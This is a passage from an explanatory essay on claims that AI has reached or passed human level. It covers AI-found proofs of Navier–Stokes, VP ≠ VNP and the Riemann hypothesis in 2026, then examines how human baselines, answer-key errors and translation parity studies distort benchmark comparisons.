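People chose the problem and steered the work. OpenAI's staff asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can blow up. After about 100 agents solved a related problem for fluids without friction, the staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They also used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

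The strategy drew heavily on work by two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they had learned to build a blow-up out of infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution. Their construction needed a force that wasn't smooth, and the AI systems overcame that obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

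Credit for the Navier–Stokes result is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with help from several AI models. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI heard about their progress and adopted the same method. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Whoever is right, no person had written a proof of the result for a model to copy.

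The second result concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table, the permanent is ad + bc, while the better-known determinant is ad − bc. Determinants can be calculated quickly even for large tables, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that permanents cannot, which computer scientists write as VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs on 23 November 2026. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic credited the discovery to an internal research version of its Claude model. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that OpenAI's proof appeared about six hours later and took a partly different approach. Since two companies' models reached the same result in partly different ways, it probably wasn't due to one system getting lucky.

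The third is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November, found by working with Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that the Lean version is 17 million lines long. It also mentions an intermediate step, the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which an OpenAI model had proved in October.

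PopCrush's *Mathematician Claims AI Helped Crack Math’s Most Infamous Unsolved Problem* reports that Alpöge guided Claude towards combining two mathematical ideas for this proof, but that Claude was far ahead of him near the end. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in the proof when he announced it. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, told reporters that he didn't think any human was about to find the proof. Progress was also faster than Anthropic expected. In August it had announced a smaller result by Claude on the same subject, and it didn't expect those techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself.

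These proofs rule out the strongest version of the human ceiling, the claim that a model trained on human text can only produce what some person already knew. This holds even though the proofs rely on earlier mathematics, because human mathematicians also build on earlier work. Anyone who had removed the last obstacle in the Navier–Stokes problem would have received full credit.

These results are weaker evidence of the quality of a single answer from a model. In Yue and colleagues' terms, running 10,000 agents for days is closer to pass@k at a very large k than to pass@1, although the agents shared ideas instead of working independently. One success among thousands of failures is enough when a computer can check the proof, but a patient has no such way to find one good reply among thousands of bad ones.

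It's also uncertain how much learning from results contributed to the proofs. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how it trained its model, and the agents could read decades of human mathematics while they worked. If Silver and Sutton are right, proofs like these are what one would expect from adding experience to human data. But AlphaGo Zero's designers could measure what self-play added because they also trained a network of the same design only on human games. Nobody has published the same comparison for the models behind these proofs.

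## How is a human baseline measured, and whom does it represent?

Human baselines are measured in very different ways. The 94% on TruthfulQA came from one person, while the neuroscience experts' 63.4% came from 171 people. Anyone measuring a baseline has to decide whom to recruit, how much to pay them, what to teach them, how much time and which tools to allow, how many questions to ask, and how to combine the answers. These decisions can easily change the score by more than the gap between people and a model.

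Most benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 conference papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found a human baseline on the task in 146 of 451 coded entries (slightly more entries than papers), or 32%. That count is generous because it includes baselines regardless of how they were obtained. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare scores.

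### Who takes the test, and on what terms

SuperGLUE, a set of English reading and reasoning tests, shows how much human baselines can differ even within one benchmark. Little more than a year after the release of its predecessor, GLUE, a model scored 88.4 on it, against an estimated 87.1 for people. In response, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced harder tests, with a human score for each. A few years later, people ranked eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard.

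*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines where the human scores came from, and does the same for SQuAD, a test in which the reader marks the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question.

| Test | Pay per hour | Questions people answered | How answers became a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiC (does a word mean the same thing in two sentences?) | not given | 300 of 1,400 | average of individual scores |
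| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | not given | all 166 | vote of four people |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | $17 | 500 of 3,000 | vote of five |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and five others | $23.75 | 100 each | vote of five |
| SQuAD 1.1 | $9 | all | one person's answer checked against other people's |
| SQuAD 2.0 | $10.50 | all | vote, with about five answers per question |

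Wang and colleagues wanted tests that most college-educated English speakers could pass, but they measured workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. For BoolQ and the five other tests in its row, workers first answered practice questions, and only those who scored at or above the median went on to the real test. The resulting scores therefore represent the better half of a group of online workers, with five voting on each answer, rather than most college-educated English speakers. For RTE, the cut-off was 65% on 20 practice questions.

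The lowest pay was $3.60 an hour, for ReCoRD, a test in which the reader fills in a missing name in a news story. People scored 91.7 on it, and the best listed model scored 96.4. Declerck and colleagues suggest that poor pay may explain part of that gap, since people who earn more by working faster have little reason to reread a passage. This is plausible, but nobody repeated the test at higher pay to check.

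Developers had fine-tuned the leading models on SuperGLUE for its tasks. One of those tasks, BoolQ, came with 9,427 training questions, whereas its human participants saw 30 examples. The models' extra practice matters a lot if the aim is to compare understanding of English, because some of their advantage may come from learning the habits of the people who wrote and labelled the questions. It doesn't matter if the aim is to find out whether a model or a person will answer more of these questions correctly.

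**Time and tools.** SQuAD 1.1 suggested that workers answer five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each. SQuAD 2.0 allowed about a minute per question. A careful reader with ten minutes would presumably make fewer mistakes, so these baselines measure quick reading. Other benchmarks have given people half an hour and full internet access for a single question, so their "human level" measures something different.

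### One person's score or a panel's vote

The last column of the table matters more than it may seem to. Suppose five people each answer 80% of questions correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 94%.

A model that scores 90% is then well above the average participant and clearly below the panel, although both human scores come from the same five people's answers. The panel's gain over the average participant depends on people making different mistakes, as with low-temperature models.

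Real questions vary in difficulty, so people tend to miss the same ones. Suppose each person is right 95% of the time on the easier 70% of questions and 45% of the time on the rest. Each person's average is still 80%. A majority vote of five is almost always right on the easier questions but right only 41% of the time on the harder ones, or 82% overall. A vote of five can therefore raise accuracy by 14 points or by only 2, depending on how much people's errors overlap, and nobody can tell which without seeing the individual answers.

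The human score of 89.0 on BoolQ is for the panel as a whole. A typical worker would have scored about 74% if the workers' errors were independent, or close to 89% if they all tended to miss the same questions. Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing every participant's answers, which would show the typical, best and worst individual scores.

WiC's baseline is an average, so voting did not raise it, but people still scored 80.0, ahead of the best listed model's 77.7. SQuAD 1.1 used a harsher rule, scoring one person's answer by whether it matched what other people had marked. If one reader marks "1905" and another marks "in 1905", their answers don't match, though neither is wrong. Declerck and colleagues think this rule probably underestimates people. The best model's lead over people in exact matches was 8.3 points on SQuAD 1.1 and 4.1 on SQuAD 2.0, where people voted. SQuAD 2.0 also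 includes some questions that have no answer, so the scoring rule may explain only part of the change.

### How many questions are enough?

Testing people is slow and expensive, so they often answer only a sample of the questions while the model answers all of them. Declerck and colleagues object to comparing scores from different sets of questions. A random sample doesn't in itself favour people or the model, but it makes the human score less precise, and researchers rarely state by how much.

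BoolQ's test set has 3,245 questions, of which people answered 100. With a score of 89%, the standard error is

√(0.89 × 0.11 / 100) = 0.031,

or 3.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so the human score is 89 ± 6. The best listed model scored 92.4, which is inside that range. The result therefore didn't establish that the model was ahead of people, even though the leaderboard ranked it higher. About 350 questions would have been enough to make a lead of 3.4 points stand out from the noise. Even then, the margin would cover only the choice of questions. A different group of workers might have done better or worse.

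The uncertainty can also make human performance look better than it is. On two other SuperGLUE tests, COPA and WSC, the panels answered all 100 sampled questions correctly, while the best models scored 99.4 and 98.6. But a panel that is wrong 3% of the time would still answer 100 in a row correctly about once in 20 tries, so the perfect scores didn't establish that people were better than the models.

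The human score for RTE has a better basis, 500 sampled questions. People scored 93.6, give or take about 2 points, and the best listed model scored 96.0, so its lead barely exceeds the margin of error. (Wang and colleagues list this test set at 300 questions, which must be a mistake if people answered 500 of them.) MultiRC has a further problem because, according to Wang and colleagues, its human score comes from an earlier, smaller release of the test set than the one used to test their models.

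The best models outscored people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tests. Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, but add that nobody could claim the opposite either. Their conclusion seems about right for BoolQ but is a little too strong for tests such as MultiRC, where the best model led by 7.8 points. Even there, the human score comes from four people whose pay and instructions are unknown.

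### ImageNet's human was mostly one person

The best-known "human-level" result in image recognition is based on an even smaller group of people. In the yearly ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph and was counted wrong only if none was correct.

Russakovsky and colleagues described the contest's human baseline in 2015. One annotator practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong. A second annotator practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, the program that won the 2014 contest, got 6.8% of the first annotator's photographs wrong and 5.8% of the second's, so it did worse than the first annotator and much better than the second.

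The annotator's 5.1% error rate became the figure for human performance. In February 2015, a team at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% and said in their paper's title that they had surpassed human-level performance. The difference was less than 0.2 points, while the uncertainty from using only 1,500 photographs is about 1.1 points in each direction, so the result doesn't show that their model did better than even that one person.

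The gap between the two annotators is a more serious problem, because the choice of photographs can't explain a difference that large. It could reflect practice, patience or talent, and two people are too few to separate these. More than a third of the first annotator's errors came from confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog, and about a quarter came from not thinking of the right category among the 1,000. A person can make either mistake while seeing the object clearly, so "human-level vision" is an odd description of what the contest measured. Someone who had studied the list for another week would probably have made fewer errors, and the Microsoft result would then have been below human level.

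### Experts and non-experts on GPQA

GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which Rein and colleagues released in 2023. They measured separate baselines for two groups. Experts, who had or were working towards a doctorate in the question's field, scored 65%. Non-experts, who had similar training in a different field, scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. The non-experts had unrestricted access to the web, apart from AI assistants, and spent over half an hour on a typical question.

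This baseline is much more informative than SuperGLUE's, because readers can tell from it that a model scoring 50% is better than a clever outsider with a search engine and worse than a specialist. But the expert figure rises to 74% if you leave out clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards.

Biologists answered the biology questions and physicists answered the physics questions, so the baseline represents a group of specialists rather than any one expert. A model that takes the whole test is compared with that group.

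Most developers now report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions chosen for quality. A question qualified only if the expert checkers agreed on it and most of the non-experts got it wrong. On this subset, the original experts scored about 81% and the non-experts about 22%, which is worse than guessing. These scores overstate the experts' ability and understate the non-experts', because the selection favored questions that the experts happened to get right and the non-experts happened to get wrong.

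Testing a new group of people avoids this problem. OpenAI later recruited experts to answer the Diamond questions, and they scored about 70%. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) compares that figure with 85–88% for leading models. Compared with the original 81%, the same models would seem to have only a small lead.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

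Developers also select questions according to what models get wrong. For example, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from 2025, tested each proposed question on several leading models before any human review and advanced only those the models failed, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice items. About 70,000 attempts produced roughly 13,000 questions that passed this filter. GPT-4o, one of the models used for filtering, scored about 3% on the finished exam.

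Such a low score results mostly from the benchmark's design. Suppose that a model and a group of experts can each answer 600 of 1,000 candidate questions, and that their successes are unrelated. If the developers drop the 600 questions that the model got right, the model scores zero on the remaining 400, while the experts still score 60%.

A second model of the same ability would also keep its 60% if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. In practice, models tend to fail on the same questions, while people often struggle with different ones, as with the neuroscience abstracts. Filtering against a few models therefore lowers the scores of most models available at the time, but lowers people's scores much less.

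Filtering this way delays saturation, and later gains on the filtered set are real gains on questions that earlier models couldn't solve. But the starting score is a poor measure of how far models were behind experts.

Wang and colleagues also selected SuperGLUE's tests for a gap between human and model performance, though to a lesser degree. They received about 30 proposals, tried the suitable ones on people and on BERT, a leading model at the time, and dropped those that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for BERT. The finished benchmark had a gap of about 18 points between people and the best model tested, partly because of this selection.

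### A sample of educated adults

Two proposals from 2026 try to replace such one-off baselines with a standard reference population. They choose very different populations.

The human baseline in the Google DeepMind framework represents adults with at least an upper secondary education. Burnell and colleagues propose reporting the percentage of these adults that an AI system outscores on each of the framework's ten abilities. A percentile has an advantage over a single human score because it accounts for variation among people. If people's scores range from 40% to 95%, for example, a model that scores 70% might outscore only half of them, and the percentile would show this.

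The top of the scale is hard to measure. Burnell and colleagues treat a system that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten abilities as matching almost anyone in the sample. But a sample of 100 people has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including nobody from the population's top 1%, in which case a system could outscore every participant without being compared with anyone at that level. A sample of 1,000 would include about ten such people. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. They also want further scrutiny before conclusions are drawn from a 99th-percentile result, because even a representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

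Model scores can also be uncertain, since the same system may produce very different results when it repeats a task. Suitable tests don't yet exist for much of the list, and Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking). The framework is a plan for a baseline and doesn't yet provide scores.

### A scale for the whole world's population

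Romero and colleagues want to express difficulty in terms of everyone alive. Let p be the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly under exam conditions. The question's level is

L = −log_B(p),

where B is the base of the scale. With B = 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that 10% can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2. Each further level is ten times as rare. A model that reliably copes with level 3 questions in some ability can then do what about one person in a thousand can. Such a scale has room at the top, where an ordinary test score would bunch everyone near 100%.

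Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimate p with language models. They start from tests that many people have taken, including the school assessments PISA and TIMSS, the public ICAR reasoning puzzles, and a short reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study. For each question, they give a language model the wording, a description of the people who took the test, and the share who got it right. They then ask the model to estimate what share of the world's population would get it right.

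One PISA question gives a formula that links a man's step length to his steps per minute, and asks for his walking speed. Of the 15-year-olds tested, 19% answered correctly, which would be level 0.7 in base 10. The language model has to adjust that figure for groups such as people who never went to secondary school, adults who have forgotten their algebra, and young children. If its estimate were 8%, the level would be 1.1.

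A language model also rates each question from 0 to 5 on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, using written descriptions of each level. To check how fast the estimated success rate falls as the rating rises, Romero and colleagues fit a straight line to the average difficulty at each rating, measured in powers of ten. If the slope is m, B = 10^m.

Each step up the original scales was supposed to make success ten times as rare, but this was wrong for most of them. For volume, which reflects how long a task takes, the fitted base is about 32, meaning that each step divides the share of people who succeed by 32. The base is about 5 for knowledge and less than 1.3 for spatial reasoning, where a higher rating hardly reduces the share who succeed. Without a correction for the base, "Level 4" therefore means very different things on different scales. Some of the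 fits are poor, and the one for social reasoning has a negative slope, probably because there were too few hard questions.

Romero and colleagues tested this extrapolation on cases where they knew the answer. They gave language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger participants or those from one country, and asked for the success rate of everyone who took the test. A simple benchmark is to use the subgroup's rate as the estimate for everyone.

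| Test | Method | Average error (percentage points) | Correlation with true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | five language models | 3.0 to 4.3 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| ICAR | subgroup's figure unchanged | 6.8 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | five language models | 12.1 to 16.4 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| TIMSS | subgroup's figure unchanged | 12.9 | 0.83 |

The language models roughly halved the error on ICAR. On TIMSS, which covers school mathematics and science in many countries, all five models made the ranking of questions worse than with no adjustment, and only two reduced the average error, by less than a point. Romero and colleagues treat the weak TIMSS results as a challenge that better models may overcome. They may be right, but these results show that the adjustment can reduce accuracy.

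Romero and colleagues grouped countries by how well the method did. In one group, which was mostly Western and English-speaking and included the United States, England and Australia, the correlation was about 0.59. In the other, which included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, it was 0.02, or almost no relationship. They read this as a sign that the method fails predictably as cultural distance from the models' training text grows. The gap is a serious weakness in a scale meant to represent the whole world, since most people live outside the countries where the method did well.

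The last step, extrapolating from the people tested to all of humanity, has no such check, and the language models give different estimates. On the ICAR puzzles, one model's estimates for the world differed from the participants' actual scores by 17 points on average, and another's by 34. At least one model's estimates must be far off, and possibly both are.

The world's population includes babies and people with dementia, so it would do worse on almost any written question than the adults in Google DeepMind's framework. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that AI may reach a "human level" based on the whole population more easily than one based on educated, healthy people. They reply that the choice of unit matters less than using it consistently, as with metres or degrees, and that any group of people can be placed on the scale once it exists. This is a good answer for researchers who compare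 scores on the scale, but a headline could still say that a model has passed the average human without mentioning that the average includes toddlers.

### What a report on a baseline should contain

Until a standard population exists, readers depend on descriptions of each baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, recommends that a report describe the participants' expertise, explain how the developers recruited them and got them to perform at their best, give statistics for the human scores, and list any differences between the people's test and the model's. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another comparison. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer who fully describes a weak baseline can still meet it.

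Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had helped write the standard, applied it to reports on leading models from spring 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They found that the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its scores were high. When they added expert scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests, and the differences on the other three were small enough that they could be noise.

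Reed and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in one of those comparisons. On a virology test, the experts had to identify every correct statement in a list, while Gemini had to choose only one answer, which is much easier. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% in the single-answer format, but in the harder format, with slightly different questions, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Because the format can change both a model's score and the gap between models, an expert baseline from one format doesn't show whether a model is ahead in the other.

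### When the human baseline uses AI

A newer problem is that people now do much of their work with AI. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can build other AI agents for a business. The builder interviews a simulated customer, writes the software and submits it for testing on new cases. For a human baseline, two people attempted each of seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code, a programming assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that the agent in the comparison used.

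| Task | People with Opus 4.8 (two attempts) | Agent running Opus 4.8 (average of three) |
|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Finding policy violations | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Banking support | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Airline support | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Answering questions from sales data | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |

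Neither side is consistently ahead. Both sides used the model, so the results are closer to an estimate of what a person adds, not a comparison of people with a model. By that measure, the person helped a lot on invoices and may have made the results worse on slides. The people elicited 83% of the customer's hidden requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for the best model tested. With only two attempts per task, small differences mean little. The agent's figures also exclude builds that failed completely, so they overstate its reliability.

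Allowing AI was reasonable if the baseline is supposed to represent applied scientists as they work in 2026. A company choosing between an agent and an employee would be considering an employee who has the same tools. But such a baseline changes whenever the assistant improves. If next year's participants score higher, the cause could be the people or a new model, so this year's score can't serve as a fixed reference. To separate the two, researchers would need to test people without AI, people with AI, and the AI alone on the same tasks.

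Undisclosed chatbot use is harder to deal with, and voting makes it worse. Suppose that 40% of online workers secretly copy their answers from the same chatbot. A panel of five then has a 32% chance of including at least three of them. In such a panel, the chatbot's answer wins every vote, so the "human" score is the chatbot's score.

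## What if the answer key is less accurate than the model?

Mistakes in a human answer key can make a good model look worse than it is and make a model that repeats those mistakes look perfect. They hardly matter while models score 40%, but they matter a great deal once models score above 90%, because the key may then contain more errors than the model makes.

### How errors in the key change a score

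Take a test made up of two-choice questions. Let a be the model's true accuracy and e the share of questions on which the key is wrong. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, it earns a mark when both are right or when both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is therefore

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With e = 10%, a model that is right 98% of the time scores 88.2% from the first term and 0.2% from the second, or 88.4% in total. The formula equals e + a(1 − 2e), so the key's errors shrink every true difference by the same factor. An 8-point gap between two models would appear as 6.4 points, but the better model would still score higher.

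That changes if a model shares the key's mistakes. The table shows four invented models, all scored with a key that is wrong on 10% of questions.

| Model | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 90% |
| Makes mistakes unrelated to the key's | 98% | 88.4% |
| Repeats three quarters of the key's errors | 88% | 93% |
| Repeats all the key's errors and makes no others | 90% | 100% |

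The third model is right on 95% of the questions with a correct key, but on the rest it gives the key's wrong answer 75% of the time. It outscores a model that never makes a mistake. This could easily happen if the people who wrote the key share a misconception with the people who wrote the training text, as in case B. It could also happen if the model has seen the key.

Very high scores can therefore be a warning sign. If auditors find that 10% of an answer key is wrong, a model that scores 95% must have matched at least half of the wrong answers.

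### What audits of answer keys have found

In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated how many labels were wrong in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged entries where a trained model confidently predicted a different label, and online workers then checked flagged entries. About half of those they checked were mislabeled. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets and was about 6% for ImageNet.

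On the mislabelled ImageNet pictures, the networks that scored best against the original labels often scored worse than simpler networks against the corrected labels. Like the third model in the table, these networks had presumably learned some of the labellers' habits from the training pictures.

An audit that checks only disagreements between the model and the key can also introduce bias. Suppose a key has 100 wrong entries out of 1,000. A model repeats 40 of them, gives the true answer to the other 60, and is right on 810 of the remaining 900 questions. It scores 85%. If auditors correct the 60 wrong entries the model disagreed with, its score rises to 91%. Its true accuracy is only 87%, because the other 40 errors stay in the key and the model still gets credit for repeating them.

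Checking a random sample avoids this. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2025) examined 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. It estimated that 6.5% of all questions had errors, including unclear wording and multiple correct options. In virology the figure was 57%, so a model's virology score meant very little.

The way Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions makes wrong answer keys more common. A question passed the filter if leading models failed it, and a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong whenever the key is wrong. If 5% of the roughly 70,000 submission attempts had a wrong key, and the models never gave the same wrong answer as the key, all 3,500 of those would have passed and made up 27% of the 13,000 questions that went on to human review.

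The review was supposed to catch such errors, but reviewers didn't have to check an author's reasoning in full if this would take more than five minutes. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used an AI agent to search the literature and had experts check 150 questions. The experts judged that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers and supported 51%, while the rest depended on assumptions. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key's answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second, and it might not be a gas.

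The exam's developers responded with their own review and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and about 15% in the public question set as a whole. The two audits used different standards, since an expert may accept an answer that some published paper contradicts. Even with an error rate of 15%, a model with perfect knowledge would score only about 85% overall.

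*HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, approving 641 unchanged, revising 1,170 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Many revisions concerned the wording or the explanation, so these counts don't show how many answers were wrong. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, so faulty questions accounted for some of the apparent gap between the models and expert knowledge.

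Programming benchmarks use tests instead of written answers, but people write the tests and can get them wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It examined 138 problems that its models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected working solutions. Those problems alone make up about 16% of the full benchmark.

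### Microsoft's claim of human parity in translation

Translation is harder to score because a sentence can have many good translations, so evaluators rely on human references or raters. Over several years, researchers re-examined the same claims of human-level translation with different raters, texts and references, and often got different results.

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known claim of human parity. The Microsoft team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of the machine's translations and of human ones. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence and one English translation, and rated how well the translation conveyed the meaning on a slider from 0 to 100. Microsoft's system was at parity with professional translators by this definition and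 significantly better than non-professionals.

Hassan and colleagues had good reason not to use references as the standard. They found that some existing references were remarkably poor and that crowd workers hired to translate often used online machine translation. They also said that parity on one test set doesn't carry over to other languages or subjects, and doesn't mean the translations are free of errors.

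Defining human parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference makes it easier to reach with a weaker study. Suppose raters compare human and machine translations and prefer the human one 58% of the time. That difference is significant with 178 judgements but not with 50, so the same system would reach human parity in the smaller study. Careless raters also make parity easier to reach, because random answers pull the preference towards 50%.

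### Whole documents, professional raters and original Chinese

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk showed professional translators pairs of Microsoft's published translations, one human and one machine, and asked them to choose the better one. The translators saw either single sentences or whole news articles.

When raters judged how well single sentences conveyed the original meaning, they preferred the machine translation 50% of the time and the human translation 41%, which wasn't a significant difference. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the machine translation 37% of the time and the human translation 52%, which was significant. The raters were professionals and the articles were originally in Chinese in both conditions, so neither fact explains the change. Other raters, who judged only the quality of the English, preferred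 the human translation in both conditions.

Some translation mistakes are visible only when sentences are read together. In an article about an app, the human translator always called it "WeChat Move the Car", whereas the machine used three different names, including "Twitter Move Car". A rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice this. Microsoft's system also translated one sentence at a time, so a system that could read the whole article might not have this weakness.

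Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) point out in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that half of the 2,001 "Chinese" sentences were originally written in English. A person had translated them into Chinese, and Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and the vocabulary was 13% more varied in the half originally written in Chinese.

Five raters who could see the neighbouring sentences ranked the translations. They ranked the human translation significantly higher than Microsoft's on text originally in Chinese. On text originally in English, they ranked the machine translation slightly higher, but not significantly. The team then reanalysed the ratings that Microsoft's crowd workers had given to isolated sentences. Among sentences originally in Chinese, the human translations were again rated significantly better. So the claim of parity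 depended partly on the choice of text, even with Microsoft's original raters and method.

The raters' expertise mattered as well. On the ranking scale that Toral and colleagues used, two professional translators put the human translation 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's, while three bilingual language researchers put it only 0.38 ahead. The professionals also agreed with each other more. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

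κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)),

where P(A) is how often two raters agree and P(E) is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.254 for the professionals and 0.130 for the others. If chance agreement were 40%, the professionals would have agreed 55% of the time and the others 48%. That is a real difference, but it comes from very few people, and even the professionals often disagreed.

Some of the same researchers later combined and extended this work in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They report that the professional translations contained significantly fewer errors than the machine's. They attribute Microsoft's finding of parity to weaknesses in the evaluation's design, although that design followed the field's best practice at the time.

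### The claims of 2019

The organisers of WMT, a yearly translation competition, corrected some of these problems in 2019. They used only text originally written in the source language and showed raters the sentences in order. The results still included one claim of superhuman performance and two of human parity. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, tested all three claims on 20 articles per language pair and gave raters the full source text.

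| Translation | Claim in 2019 | Translators preferring human / machine | Toral's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | superhuman | 37% / 35% | parity |
| English to Russian | parity | 42% / 34% | human better |
| German to English | parity | 46% / 34% and 57% / 35% (two translators) | human better |

The English-to-German result is better evidence of parity than a small study would be. Leaving out ties, translators preferred the human version 51% of the time in 432 judgements, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so a strong preference for either side is unlikely. But the result covers only one system and 20 articles, and one of the two translators leaned towards the human version and the other slightly towards the machine's.

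The German-to-English case comes closest to having a wrong answer key. The 2019 raters compared each candidate with a human reference, and they scored a second human translation about as highly as the machine's. When Toral had raters compare all three versions directly, the two translators clearly preferred the second human translation to the reference, which they considered no better than the machine's version. The reference was also worded more like the machine's translation than like the other human's. The second human translation therefore probably lost points in 2019 for differing from a worse translation that served as the key.

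A third rater, who was not a translator, preferred the machine translation to the better human one by 66% to 19%. The same machine output can be worse than human, equal to human or better than human, depending on which human translation and which rater you choose.

### When the raters become the limit

Developers can't hire translators to assess every small change to a system, so they use automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations. Researchers judge a metric by how well its scores agree with human ratings. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025), Proietti, Perrella and Navigli judged human evaluators the same way and ranked them alongside the metrics. The best metrics often ranked level with the human evaluators or higher.

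This doesn't establish that the metrics judge translations better than people. Suppose the raters who supply the answer key pick the better of two translations 80% of the time, and a second group is equally accurate but makes its mistakes independently. The two groups agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A metric that is right only 75% of the time can still agree with the key 79% of the time if it repeats 60% of the key's mistakes. Many metrics are trained on earlier human ratings, so shared mistakes are likely. Proietti and colleagues also urge caution and ask whether researchers can still reliably measure further improvement.

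The Last Translation Benchmark, which Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) released with contributions up to September 2026, replaces overall ratings with specific checks. Contributors wrote 3,456 examples in 109 languages, each with a correct translation and rules for what a good translation must get right. In one example, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, so the Czech translation mustn't use the usual word for a female nurse. An example qualified only if all but two of up to ten systems failed it, the human translation passed, and a second contributor approved it. A language model checks new translations against the rules.

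The best of 29 systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed between 37% and 44% of a 911-example subset, depending on which model did the checking. Contributors chose examples that models got wrong, so this isn't an estimate of how often it fails in ordinary use. The human translations had a pass rate of at least 90%, but the same people wrote the translations and the rules, so that figure isn't an independent baseline.

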